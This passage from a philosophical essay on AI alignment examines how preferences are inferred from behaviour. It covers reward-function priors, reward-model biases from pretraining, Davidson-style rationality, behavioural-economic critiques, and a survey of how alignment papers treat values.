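Choosing features is the strictest of these methods, because it gives zero probability to every reward function the features can't express. Skalse and Abate discuss a similar restriction, under which rewards can depend on the present state and the action but not on what happens next. Reward then can't be shifted between successor states, so the theorem about new transition probabilities no longer applies. But the restriction helps only if the person's real reward function meets it. In the café, it forces the program to treat ordering the fish sandwich as worth 1 whatever is inside. This leaves the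 program with one reward function instead of two, but it is the wrong one, so the program will still predict 88 per cent after the recipe changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity can't separate a person's wants from his mistakes, but it may do better once the engineer knows how the person makes mistakes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity, a preference for few non-zero rewards, as one of its priors. In the example of the tins, sparsity favours the sensible answer, because the original function has one non-zero reward and the shaped one has three. In the café example, it favours the wrong answer, because a function that rewards only ordering the fish sandwich is sparser than one with separate values for tuna and anchovies.

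The third prior, a network's own inductive bias, is hard to study in isolation. If a reward model overvalues long answers, the cause may be the network, its training data, or both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one surface feature, such as extra length from redundant phrases. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models had generalized in a way that people would reject. But the training data also allowed the models to rely on such features, so the result doesn't show how much the network itself contributed.

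### Love and freedom

The evidence about pretraining is much better. Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the reward model starts with a prior that nobody wrote down. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built from two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

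One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across all ten models and 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions, which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. The difference was of medium size. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement, while those for the Llama group included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

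Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the language models themselves. They used a standard result about what happens when engineers train a language model on a reward r while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. The probability of an answer y to a question x becomes

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,r(x,y)\big)$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model π<sub>base</sub> in place of the prior. We can also use the formula backwards, treating any model as a trained version of another and calculating the reward that would have produced it. Christian and colleagues did this for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, weighting each word by how likely the models were to use it. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew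 with model size.

They also trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of that data. We should expect this if pretraining acts as a prior and the comparisons contain little evidence about the question. Thousands of judgments about which answer is more helpful may barely change the relative value a reward model assigns to love and freedom. One-word answers to such a big question are an odd test, and both families date from 2024, but the experiment isolates the effect of the starting model unusually well.

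*RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, reports that reward models scored text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, and that differences in training data did not explain this.

Pretraining on human text probably excludes the desire to live for an even number of weeks, since almost nobody writes as if they wanted that. In this respect it works like Lewis's appeal to reasonableness. But two companies that trained on human text ended up with noticeably different priors, and a rater's clicks don't determine which prior is closer to her own values. This kind of prior also raises a philosophical problem, because it draws on what people have written about their wants, and a naturalistic theory still has to explain the content of those wants.

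### Which variables the wants are about

The priors considered so far choose between reward functions over a given list of states. A prior must also specify those states. The shopper divides the fish counter into tuna and other things, but tinned tuna can come from several species, so a program that sorted fish only by species would have no single variable for what he wants.

*The Pointers Problem*, a post on an AI alignment forum, discusses this difficulty, which John Wentworth had raised in an earlier post. Wentworth claims that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. A latent variable is something people posit to explain why the things they observe go together. If low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest often occur together, we might posit a single condition, depression, that causes all of them. Many psychologists think there is no such underlying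 condition and that depression is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another.

Suppose people want to get rid of depression but can only think of it as one condition, while an AI system models every link in the cluster and has no variable for depression. Even if the system knows exactly what people want in their own terms, it still doesn't know what to do. Adopting their model would waste its better understanding, and making them believe that depression has gone wouldn't give them what they want. *The Pointers Problem* treats this problem as separate from the question of which reward function fits the evidence, because it would remain even if we knew everyone's values and beliefs precisely.

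Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. The post objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. It proposes that the system's estimates should track the things people care about, by the standards of people's own beliefs. A patient might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed he is more than his own, even if he couldn't follow her theory. He needs to believe that her estimate tracks how depressed he actually is. A correlation between her estimate and his own wouldn't be enough, since she could achieve that by misleading him.

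The hardest case is a preference about something that doesn't exist. Members of a community might try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and explain in those terms why people should be honest and diligent and why murder is wrong. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might drop the explanation but keep the rest of their morality, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or keep only what they would have valued anyway. A program could perhaps predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

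These cases also count against naturalness as the main test of eligibility, though the post doesn't discuss Lewis. The members of this community want their ancestors' ghosts to be happy, and no accurate model of the world has a variable for the happiness of ghosts. If people wanted only what was natural, any system with an accurate model would already have the right variables.

### Outcomes nobody has faced

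Even with the right variables, a program records people's responses to very few of the outcomes they care about. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour places no constraint on the rewards for events that never happen. De Font-Reaulx calls the practical difficulty the value generalization problem. A program has to use a small sample of ordinary choices to predict how a person would value new technologies and unprecedented disasters. The problem grows as AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes.

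Statistics can help in some areas. Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like from the tastes of similar listeners. But this works less well for highly personal situations, and it can't work for outcomes without precedent. De Font-Reaulx argues that people solve the problem differently. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

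His proposal is that most values depend on more basic ones, so a program can infer some values from others. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x<sub>i</sub> that the person cares about:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. For example, if having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks a vaccine cuts her risk from 15 to 5 per cent, then the impact of being vaccinated is −5 − (−15), or 10. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero. Given her beliefs and the value of 10 she places on the vaccine, a program can work backwards to infer how much she dislikes flu, and then predict that she would also value a new drug that prevents it.

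This is a good account of how values can extend to new cases, and it amounts to a prior in favour of coherent wants. But the inference from the vaccine to the flu depends on de Font-Reaulx's stated assumption that being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for Miriam. He doesn't discuss other reasons she might have for getting vaccinated, such as protecting a frail grandmother or keeping a job that requires it. If her employer's rule accounts for 7 of the 10 points, flu is worth only −30 to her.

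The ambiguities from the start of this section also apply here, though the connection is a reconstruction. Suppose one function gives −100 for having flu, and another gives 10 for being vaccinated and nothing for anything else. Ignoring discounting, potential shaping followed by a shift between successor states turns the first into the second. The two functions therefore predict the same behaviour as long as the vaccine works equally well. If a new strain appears and Miriam knows that the vaccine does nothing against it, the first function predicts that she will stay at home and the second that she will still go to the clinic. Seeing what she did that winter would help to distinguish between them.

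De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research to support the idea that values depend on one another, but reports no test of a program that uses the idea. He also leaves open what a program should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. The method is most convincing when a new outcome, such as a scorpion or a catastrophe, affects something nearly everyone wants. It offers much less help to people who have just learned there are no ghosts, because they no longer know which of their other values to reason from.

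## Are the assumptions descriptive or normative?

An engineer who thinks it very unlikely that anyone wants to live for an even number of weeks is making a prediction about people. She may find the desire silly, but that wouldn't affect how her program works. Other assumptions are harder to classify. If a program counts a woman's cigarettes as mistakes because she says she would like to quit, it isn't obvious whether the engineer has described the woman or judged her. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the assumption normative in either case, because behaviour alone can't support it. Other writers use the word differently, and some of their disagreements are only about what it means.

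### Four senses of "normative assumption"

The names and the division in this table are a reconstruction.

| Sense | An assumption is normative in this sense if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unobservable | No amount of behaviour could establish it | The picture on the tin misleads the shopper without changing what he wants |
| Norm-based | It uses a standard of rationality to predict what people do | The shopper usually takes the option with the highest expected utility |
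| Evaluative | It is true only if someone ought to choose otherwise | The smoker ought not to light another cigarette |
| Authority | It settles whose judgment should count | If the smoker and her doctor disagree about what is a mistake, the smoker's view prevails |

Norm-based assumptions are the easiest to misunderstand. A chess commentator can often predict a grandmaster's next move by working out which move is best. The commentator uses a standard of good chess, but whether the prediction is right depends on what the grandmaster plays, not on how anyone ought to play, and the commentator need not want the grandmaster to play well. The Boltzmann model works in the same way. It predicts that people will usually choose what is best by their own standards, and it would be accurate if they did, even if maximising expected utility were a foolish way to live.

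An evaluative assumption can be true of someone who makes no mistake about what she wants. For example, perhaps a contented smoker ought to stop for her children's sake. An authority assumption is more a decision than a description, so psychologists can't confirm or refute it, though people can argue for or against it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The suspicion that preference inference quietly judges people can be turned into an argument, which is also a reconstruction:

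1. To recover a person's wants from behaviour, an observer must sort the behaviour into what expresses a want and what is an error.
2. Behaviour doesn't determine how to sort it.
3. To call something an error is to say that the person fell short of a standard they ought to meet.
4. Therefore, every inference from behaviour to wants has an evaluative premise.

Some methods seem to do no sorting because they assume that people make no errors. Ng and Russell's is one, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions another, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people always pick the option they value most at that moment but their values fluctuate. Assuming no errors is itself a way of sorting, so every method does sort, as the argument requires. But the conclusion is already too broad, because an observer who finds no errors doesn't accuse anyone of falling short.

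Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the claim that behaviour doesn't determine which actions reflect a person's desires and which are mistakes. What follows depends on how seriously we take their comparison with Hume.

### Hume's gap and the planner's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. In their version, a person's behaviour is what is, and the person's reward function is what ought to be. They also put the point in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy π, given a reward function R, is

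$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner p.

Suppose the pictures on a tin of tuna and a tin of anchovies have been swapped. An attentive shopper reads the small print and takes the fish he wants, while a hasty one goes by the picture and takes the other. If equal numbers of shoppers want tuna and anchovies, and 80 per cent of shoppers are hasty, a shopper who takes the anchovies wants tuna with probability 0.8. If only 10 per cent are hasty, the probability is 0.1. The inference depends on how many shoppers are hasty, and nobody can work that out from their purchases without first knowing what they want.

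The proportion of hasty shoppers is therefore unobservable in the sense defined above, but it is still a fact about how people shop, not about how they ought to. Similarly, astronomers need assumptions as well as starlight to derive the age of the universe, and those assumptions are descriptive.

Hume's gap separates values from all facts, including facts about people's minds. Someone who knew exactly what the smoker wanted could still ask whether she ought to have it. The theorem describes a different gap, between behaviour and wants, which are both matters of fact. So the claim that behaviour doesn't determine the sorting shows only that preference inference needs unobservable assumptions, not that any of them are evaluative.

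The comparison would be exact if a "reward function" meant what an AI system ought to bring about on someone's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann have this use in mind, since they introduce the problem as part of making AI systems serve human values. But a reward function in that sense is no longer just a record of what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticizes a similar ambiguity among AI researchers, who use "reward" for how desirable something is in itself, for a biological signal that drives learning, and for a state's usefulness as a means. An engineer who doesn't distinguish these meanings can move from "she wants cigarettes" to "the system should bring her cigarettes" without noticing the added premise.

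### Where a standard of error comes from

The argument now depends on the claim that errors are failures to do what one ought to do. This isn't true of errors in general. A burglar who leaves his gloves at home has made a mistake, and a detective can say so without thinking that he ought to have worn them, because she is applying his standard rather than her own.

An observer can identify standards of error in at least three ways without making evaluative assumptions. She can compare a choice with what people typically do. She can look for a cause that disrupts the process by which wants normally lead to action. Or she can ask which standards the person endorses. The table shows how these standards apply to three kinds of choice.

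| Choice | Typical psychology | Causal mechanism | The person's own standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoker who wishes to quit lights a cigarette | Not an error | Unclear | An error |
| An irrelevant number changes what someone will pay | Not an error | An error | An error |
| Someone chooses inconsistently between gambles | Not an error | Unclear | Depends on the person |

Suppose a woman smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says she wishes she could quit. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will assign a high reward to smoking and treat her rare days without cigarettes as slips. Her smoking is not an error by the standard of typical psychology either, since many smokers keep smoking while wishing they could stop.

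Nicotine produces a craving, and the craving makes a smoker light up. This causal story doesn't show whether the craving interferes with what she wants or is simply how a desire for cigarettes works. On Dretske's account, the craving is a desire because it makes cigarettes reinforcing. To classify it as interference, we would already need to know that she doesn't want to smoke.

The answer is clearer if the smoker is judged by her own standards. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who is content with an addiction from one who wants not to be moved by the craving. By this standard, smoking is a mistake for the unwilling smoker but not for the contented one, and an observer can report this without any view about whether people ought to smoke. The standard is harder to use if the woman resolves to quit every morning and cheerfully abandons the plan every evening,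 because she endorses different things at different times and somebody has to decide which to count as her own standard.

Suppose a woman in an experiment writes down the last two digits of her social security number, 12, and then offers $8 for a box of chocolates. Had the digits been 78, she would have offered $20. We can call this effect an error without an evaluative premise, because an experimenter can show that changing the digits changes her offer even though the digits carry no information about the chocolates, and she would probably disown their influence if she knew about it. It isn't an error by the standard of typical psychology, since most people are susceptible to it.

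This doesn't tell us what the chocolates are worth to her. The low offer may be too low, the high one too high, or both. A program could average her offers over many random numbers and get $14, but this is only what she would offer on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding. If that is right, she may have had no exact price in mind before anyone asked. In that case, the random number would still be an influence that shouldn't count by her own standards, but there would be no true price for it to distort.

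**The Allais choices.** In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that has troubled decision theorists ever since:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the values of the three prizes. If these people maximise expected utility, their preference for A implies that

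$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)$$

and their preference for D implies exactly the opposite. They violate the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options shouldn't change which of them a person prefers. A and B differ from C and D only in having an extra 89 per cent chance of $1 million in place of the same chance of nothing.

A Boltzmann model based on expected utility has to treat part of this pattern as noise. Suppose a woman faces each choice equally often, and takes A in one and D in the other 80 per cent of the time. If nothing is worth 0 and $1 million is worth 1, both choices depend on the same difference in expected utility, 0.11 − 0.10u(5). The best fit makes this difference zero, so $5 million is worth 1.1. The fitted model therefore implies that the extra $4 million matters to her only a tenth as much as the first million, and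 that she chooses at random each time, even though both her preferences are quite stable.

These choices aren't errors by the standard of typical human psychology, because they are common. Prospect theory attributes them to the extra weight people give to certainty, but this leaves open whether that weight distorts their judgment or reflects something they want. People also differ in whether these choices violate their own standards. Leonard Savage made similar choices, decided on reflection that they were a mistake, and changed them, while Allais thought they were perfectly reasonable.

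An engineer who counts the Allais pattern as an error for everybody therefore can't be relying on any of the three descriptive standards. She must think that people ought to obey the independence axiom, which is an evaluative assumption. She could avoid that assumption by using a model in which certainty is one of the things people want.

So the argument fails as a general claim about preference inference, though its conclusion is true of some methods. Even where its premise about errors is false, a difficulty remains, because the three descriptive standards often disagree and facts about the person don't determine which one to use. A psychologist can choose whichever suits her research, but an engineer who chooses one for a system that will fetch the cigarettes, or hide them, is making an authority assumption.

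### Without rationality, no wants

Donald Davidson's work suggests a more ambitious defence of the argument. Perhaps a creature can have desires only if it mostly conforms to norms of rationality. On this constitutive view, anyone who attributes a desire has already applied those norms, so they aren't just one possible source of standards among several.

Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that Davidson's principle of charity requires two kinds of consistency. One is logical. Andy can't think that Harry is a bachelor unless he also thinks that Harry is an unmarried man. The other is instrumental. If Sheila proposes to Harry, she must want to marry him or want something else that she expects a proposal to bring about. Attitudes get their content partly from these connections, so the less coherent a person's attitudes are, the less definite their content is. In a passage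 that Oswald quotes, Davidson writes that unless we find enough rationality in people, "we cannot identify the contents of their words and thoughts".

The case for this view is strong. Suppose a man is said to want tuna and to believe it is on the left, but he is equally likely to reach left, reach right or start singing, and the same is true of everything else he supposedly wants. Nothing about him would make it truer that he wants tuna than that he wants an umbrella. If so, rough rationality is a condition of there being any desires to infer, rather than a hypothesis that engineers impose on people. The failure of Shah and colleagues' program to learn everything from scratch is weaker evidence, because it concerns only what an observer can find out, and the simulated walkers did have rewards.

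Psychologists' evidence of widespread bias doesn't refute the constitutive view. In *Normativism Defended*, Wedgwood (2007) holds that having a concept requires a disposition to conform to basic rational requirements. A disposition can exist without showing itself, just as a sugar lump kept in a plastic bag is still soluble. On this view, people behave irrationally when something interferes with the disposition or conditions are abnormal. This allows for error but brings back Whyte's problem of saying which conditions are normal.

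### Constitutive principles that aren't norms

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that rationality may be necessary for thought but deny that this makes thought normative. García-Carpintero's *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts* describes Glüer and Wikforss as holding that constitutive accounts of content conflict with normative ones. Roughly, if having a certain belief consists partly in its connections with other attitudes, nobody can have the belief without those connections, whereas a thinker can violate a norm.

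A defender of Davidson can reply that people do break the rules of rationality in individual cases. According to Lillehammer, Davidson regarded incoherence as a normative failure. But the constitutive principle requires only that most of a person's attitudes fit together. It is compatible with any particular lapse, so it can't make that lapse wrong. A separate norm might, but the constitutive argument gives no reason to believe there is one.

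Glüer and Wikforss also raise a dilemma about how norms could fix what thoughts are about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) discusses in detail. Suppose a shopper's belief gets its content from his following a rule, such as believing that a tin holds tuna only if it does. To be guided by this rule, he must first form a view about what is in the tin, so the guidance comes too late to give that view its content. Following a rule also seems to require attitudes towards the rule, and the content of those attitudes would need further rules, which leads to a regress. If the rules don't guide him at all, it is hard to see what they contribute. *Rules Regresses* argues that the situation is slightly more complicated than this dilemma. The encyclopedia concludes that the normative view may be viable only if the rules apply to people whatever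 their attitudes.

Anandi Hattiangadi, whose objection to Whyte came up earlier, argues against inferring obligation from correctness. If "green" means green, applying the word to a red apple is incorrect, but it doesn't follow that the speaker has done something she ought not to do. "Correct" may only distinguish true uses of the word from false ones. An obligation to apply "green" to every green thing would also be impossible to meet. The same reasoning works for choices, though this extension is a reconstruction. Saying that the anchovies don't satisfy the shopper's desire classifies them as an outcome that doesn't fit it, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have chosen differently.

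Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, quotes Hattiangadi's analogy that a person ought to carry an umbrella in the rain, but a theory of rain doesn't have to explain that. Similarly, an AI assistant probably ought to bring the shopper tuna because he wants it. That is a reason to find out what he wants, but it doesn't make his wanting tuna a normative fact.

The outcome matters for naturalistic theories of content, which may use only non-normative facts. Hattiangadi adapts G. E. Moore's open-question argument to suggest that if meaning were normative, nobody could reduce it to natural facts. Moore had pointed out that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, it still makes sense to ask whether things with that property are good. Liebesman objects that the argument is no more convincing for meaning than for ethics, and that a difference between concepts needn't be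 a difference between facts. In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), David Papineau offers naturalists another reply. He argues that norms of judgment come from moral or personal values, especially the value people place on truth, in which case they would raise no special problem about content. Hattiangadi's own position gives naturalists only limited support. According to a review of the 2007 book *Oughts and Thoughts*, Hattiangadi believes that there are facts about meaning but that every account of them so far has failed.

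It seems most plausible that approximate rationality may well be necessary for having wants, but that this makes the engineer's assumption norm-based, not evaluative. Even if Glüer, Wikforss and Hattiangadi are wrong, the constitutive view wouldn't settle the cases of the smoker, the woman buying chocolates and the person who makes the Allais choices, because all three people are coherent enough to interpret.

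Davidson hoped that interpretation would reveal more extensive agreement. He thought that an interpreter has to find other people's values largely similar to her own, and that enlightened people who understood one another would agree on basic values. Lillehammer grants Davidson's theory of mind but argues that it supports agreement only about a limited range of fairly basic values. For example, Harry and Andy can understand each other even if Harry prefers ice cream and Andy prefers pickled eels. According to Lillehammer, Davidson himself regarded questions of justice and social welfare as remote from the values that make someone an agent.

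### The economists' inner rational agent

Economists face the same problem whenever they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If a diner takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, his choices don't show which he prefers.

In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to handle such cases. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this test, cake is better for the diner than stale bread if he never takes the bread when there is cake, but neither cake nor fruit is better for him if he sometimes takes each over the other. This ranking requires no theory of error, but it leaves many options unranked.

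To rank more of them, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside choices that people make when they misunderstand their situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step out in front of traffic coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors want to be run over. The evidence for setting such choices aside can come from psychology and neuroscience, so what counts as a mistake is mostly a causal question. This standard works well for traffic and misleading labels, but it is less clear that the diner with the cake misunderstands anything.

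In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised what they call preference purification, a tendency among behavioural economists to treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly divides a human being into an inner rational agent with consistent preferences and a psychological shell that prevents the agent from acting on them.

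They object that psychology gives us little reason to believe in the inner agent. Suppose the diner had perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. He might still find cake more tempting when it was at the front. His taste would depend on the display, but his reasoning would contain no mistake for the economist to correct, so the economist would have no basis for saying which dessert he really preferred.

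Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function corresponds to the inner agent and their planner to the shell, although this comparison is a reconstruction. Their theorem shows that we can divide any policy in this way. Infante and colleagues deny that there has to be a true division. If they are right, an engineer with perfect knowledge of a person's mind could still fail to find the reward function, because there might not be one. This seems right about the cake and the chocolates but not about the misleading label, since the shopper has a definite aim that the picture keeps them from achieving.

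### Utility theory as description and as standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects expected utility theory both as a description of people and as a standard for them. It argues that the theory misdescribes people not only because they are biased, but also because they sometimes can't rank options that are good in very different ways. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a richer country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good.

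A preferential gap like this differs from indifference. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a month in one country would lead her to choose it, whereas with a gap she may remain just as torn. Suppose she picks each country half the time, with or without the extra money. The Boltzmann model can fit this behaviour only by giving the money no value, even though she would always take it if nothing else were at stake.

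The paper proposes modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate their options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty. They then weigh the results against one another where they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide what to do. The paper recommends explaining mistakes by resource rationality, the idea that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. This norm-based assumption may succeed where a preference for simple explanations fails, because it favours explanations on which people are trying to get what they want.

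Resource rationality isn't an automatic solution. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, that biases were the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and point out that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also recommends resource rationality for its normative appeal. This forgiving standard gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, and links their preferences to what they would do if more thoughtful and better informed. The extra weight could be purely descriptive, if people make fewer slips when they take their time. But identifying someone's preferences with what a more reflective version of her would choose goes beyond description. If a smoker says that her reflective self worries too much, letting that self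 overrule her is an authority assumption.

The case for expected utility theory as a standard for how people ought to choose rests largely on arguments that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose the woman swaps her place in the democracy for a place in the richer country, because she has no preference against doing so. She then swaps that for a place in the democracy with $100 less a month. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she ends up with a strictly worse option than the one she started with. The paper cites Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this, while keeping her incomplete preferences, by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up the democracy with the full income, so she refuses the democracy with less.

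The paper adds that maximising expected utility is often computationally intractable, and that the theory rules out very little behaviour, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. The theory also covers how people should pursue their preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. For these reasons, the paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This proposal openly makes an authority assumption. Whether that assumption is right doesn't depend on whether people maximise utility, so someone could accept the paper's criticisms of the theory and still prefer a system that simply did what its user asked.

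### How people want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner proposes letting people choose the model used to infer their own preferences. In *Goodhart*, he argues that humans are physical systems and that we can infer their preferences only after choosing a way to model them. Several models may fit equally well, and all of them can be acceptable. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Steiner rejects the way researchers often apply this law to AI, which is to imagine that people have a set of True Values and that a system optimising even slightly different ones will end in disaster. In his account, errors show up as disagreements between sets of inferred values.

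Steiner thinks that a system should choose between models by learning people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how it models them. A smoker might want an assistant to treat her craving as an addiction. In Steiner's view, this approach needs no deeper justification, and a system behaves badly if it models people in ways they would disapprove of. The view combines a descriptive standard with an authority assumption, because what people endorse is a psychological fact, but the decision to follow it is normative.

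Steiner admits that the proposal is self-referential, since a system has to model people to find out how they want to be modelled, but considers this acceptable. The smoker shows why it might not always be. A model that treats whatever she does as what she wants will infer that she wants cigarettes and so, presumably, an assistant that supplies them. A model that treats her considered statements as the best guide will infer that she wants help to quit. Under each model, she would approve of being modelled that way, so her meta-preferences can't be used to choose between them until someone has chosen a starting point.

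This objection is a reconstruction, and Steiner partly answers it. A system doesn't have to find a unique set of values if it accepts any set that people could reasonably be said to have, and avoids pushing the world into situations where the models diverge sharply or the idea of human preferences no longer makes sense. That is sensible advice for an unfamiliar future, but it doesn't help with the smoker, because the models already give different answers about what to do when she asks for a cigarette.

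### What 94 papers assume

Most alignment research doesn't discuss these choices explicitly. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute at the Technical University of Munich, says that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that behaving in line with people's preferences means behaving in line with their values. It also points out that some kinds of preference reflect people's needs and desires better than others.

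In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and kept the 94 that were about aligning AI with values. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

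| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe "values" | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Bases values on principles instead | 9% |
| Uses utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly | 87% |
| Treats values as static | 53% |
| Doesn't say which group's values to follow | 91% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The readers agreed about utility maximisation in 84 per cent of cases and about preferences and principles in 86 per cent, but about whether values were static in only 51 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.37 for utility maximisation, 0.22 for whether a paper defined values, and 0.13 for whether values were static. Kappa tends to be low when most papers fall into the same category, so the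 score for utility maximisation is less worrying than it looks. The figure for static values is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The four starting papers are all about human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most of the papers citing them use preferences and maximise a reward. A sample that started from work on written constitutions or democratic deliberation might look different.

An engineer can use a utility function because it predicts ratings well enough, without believing that it captures what people value. So Smart and colleagues are wrong to infer that anyone who adopts this framework must at least believe that values are individual, rational, static and reducible to a single scale. The figures show that researchers rarely say which kind of assumption they are making.

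The finding about whose values to follow is harder to dismiss, because a system trained on people's judgments always follows somebody's. In one of the four starting papers, the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions acknowledges that the result is aligned with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the company's labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.
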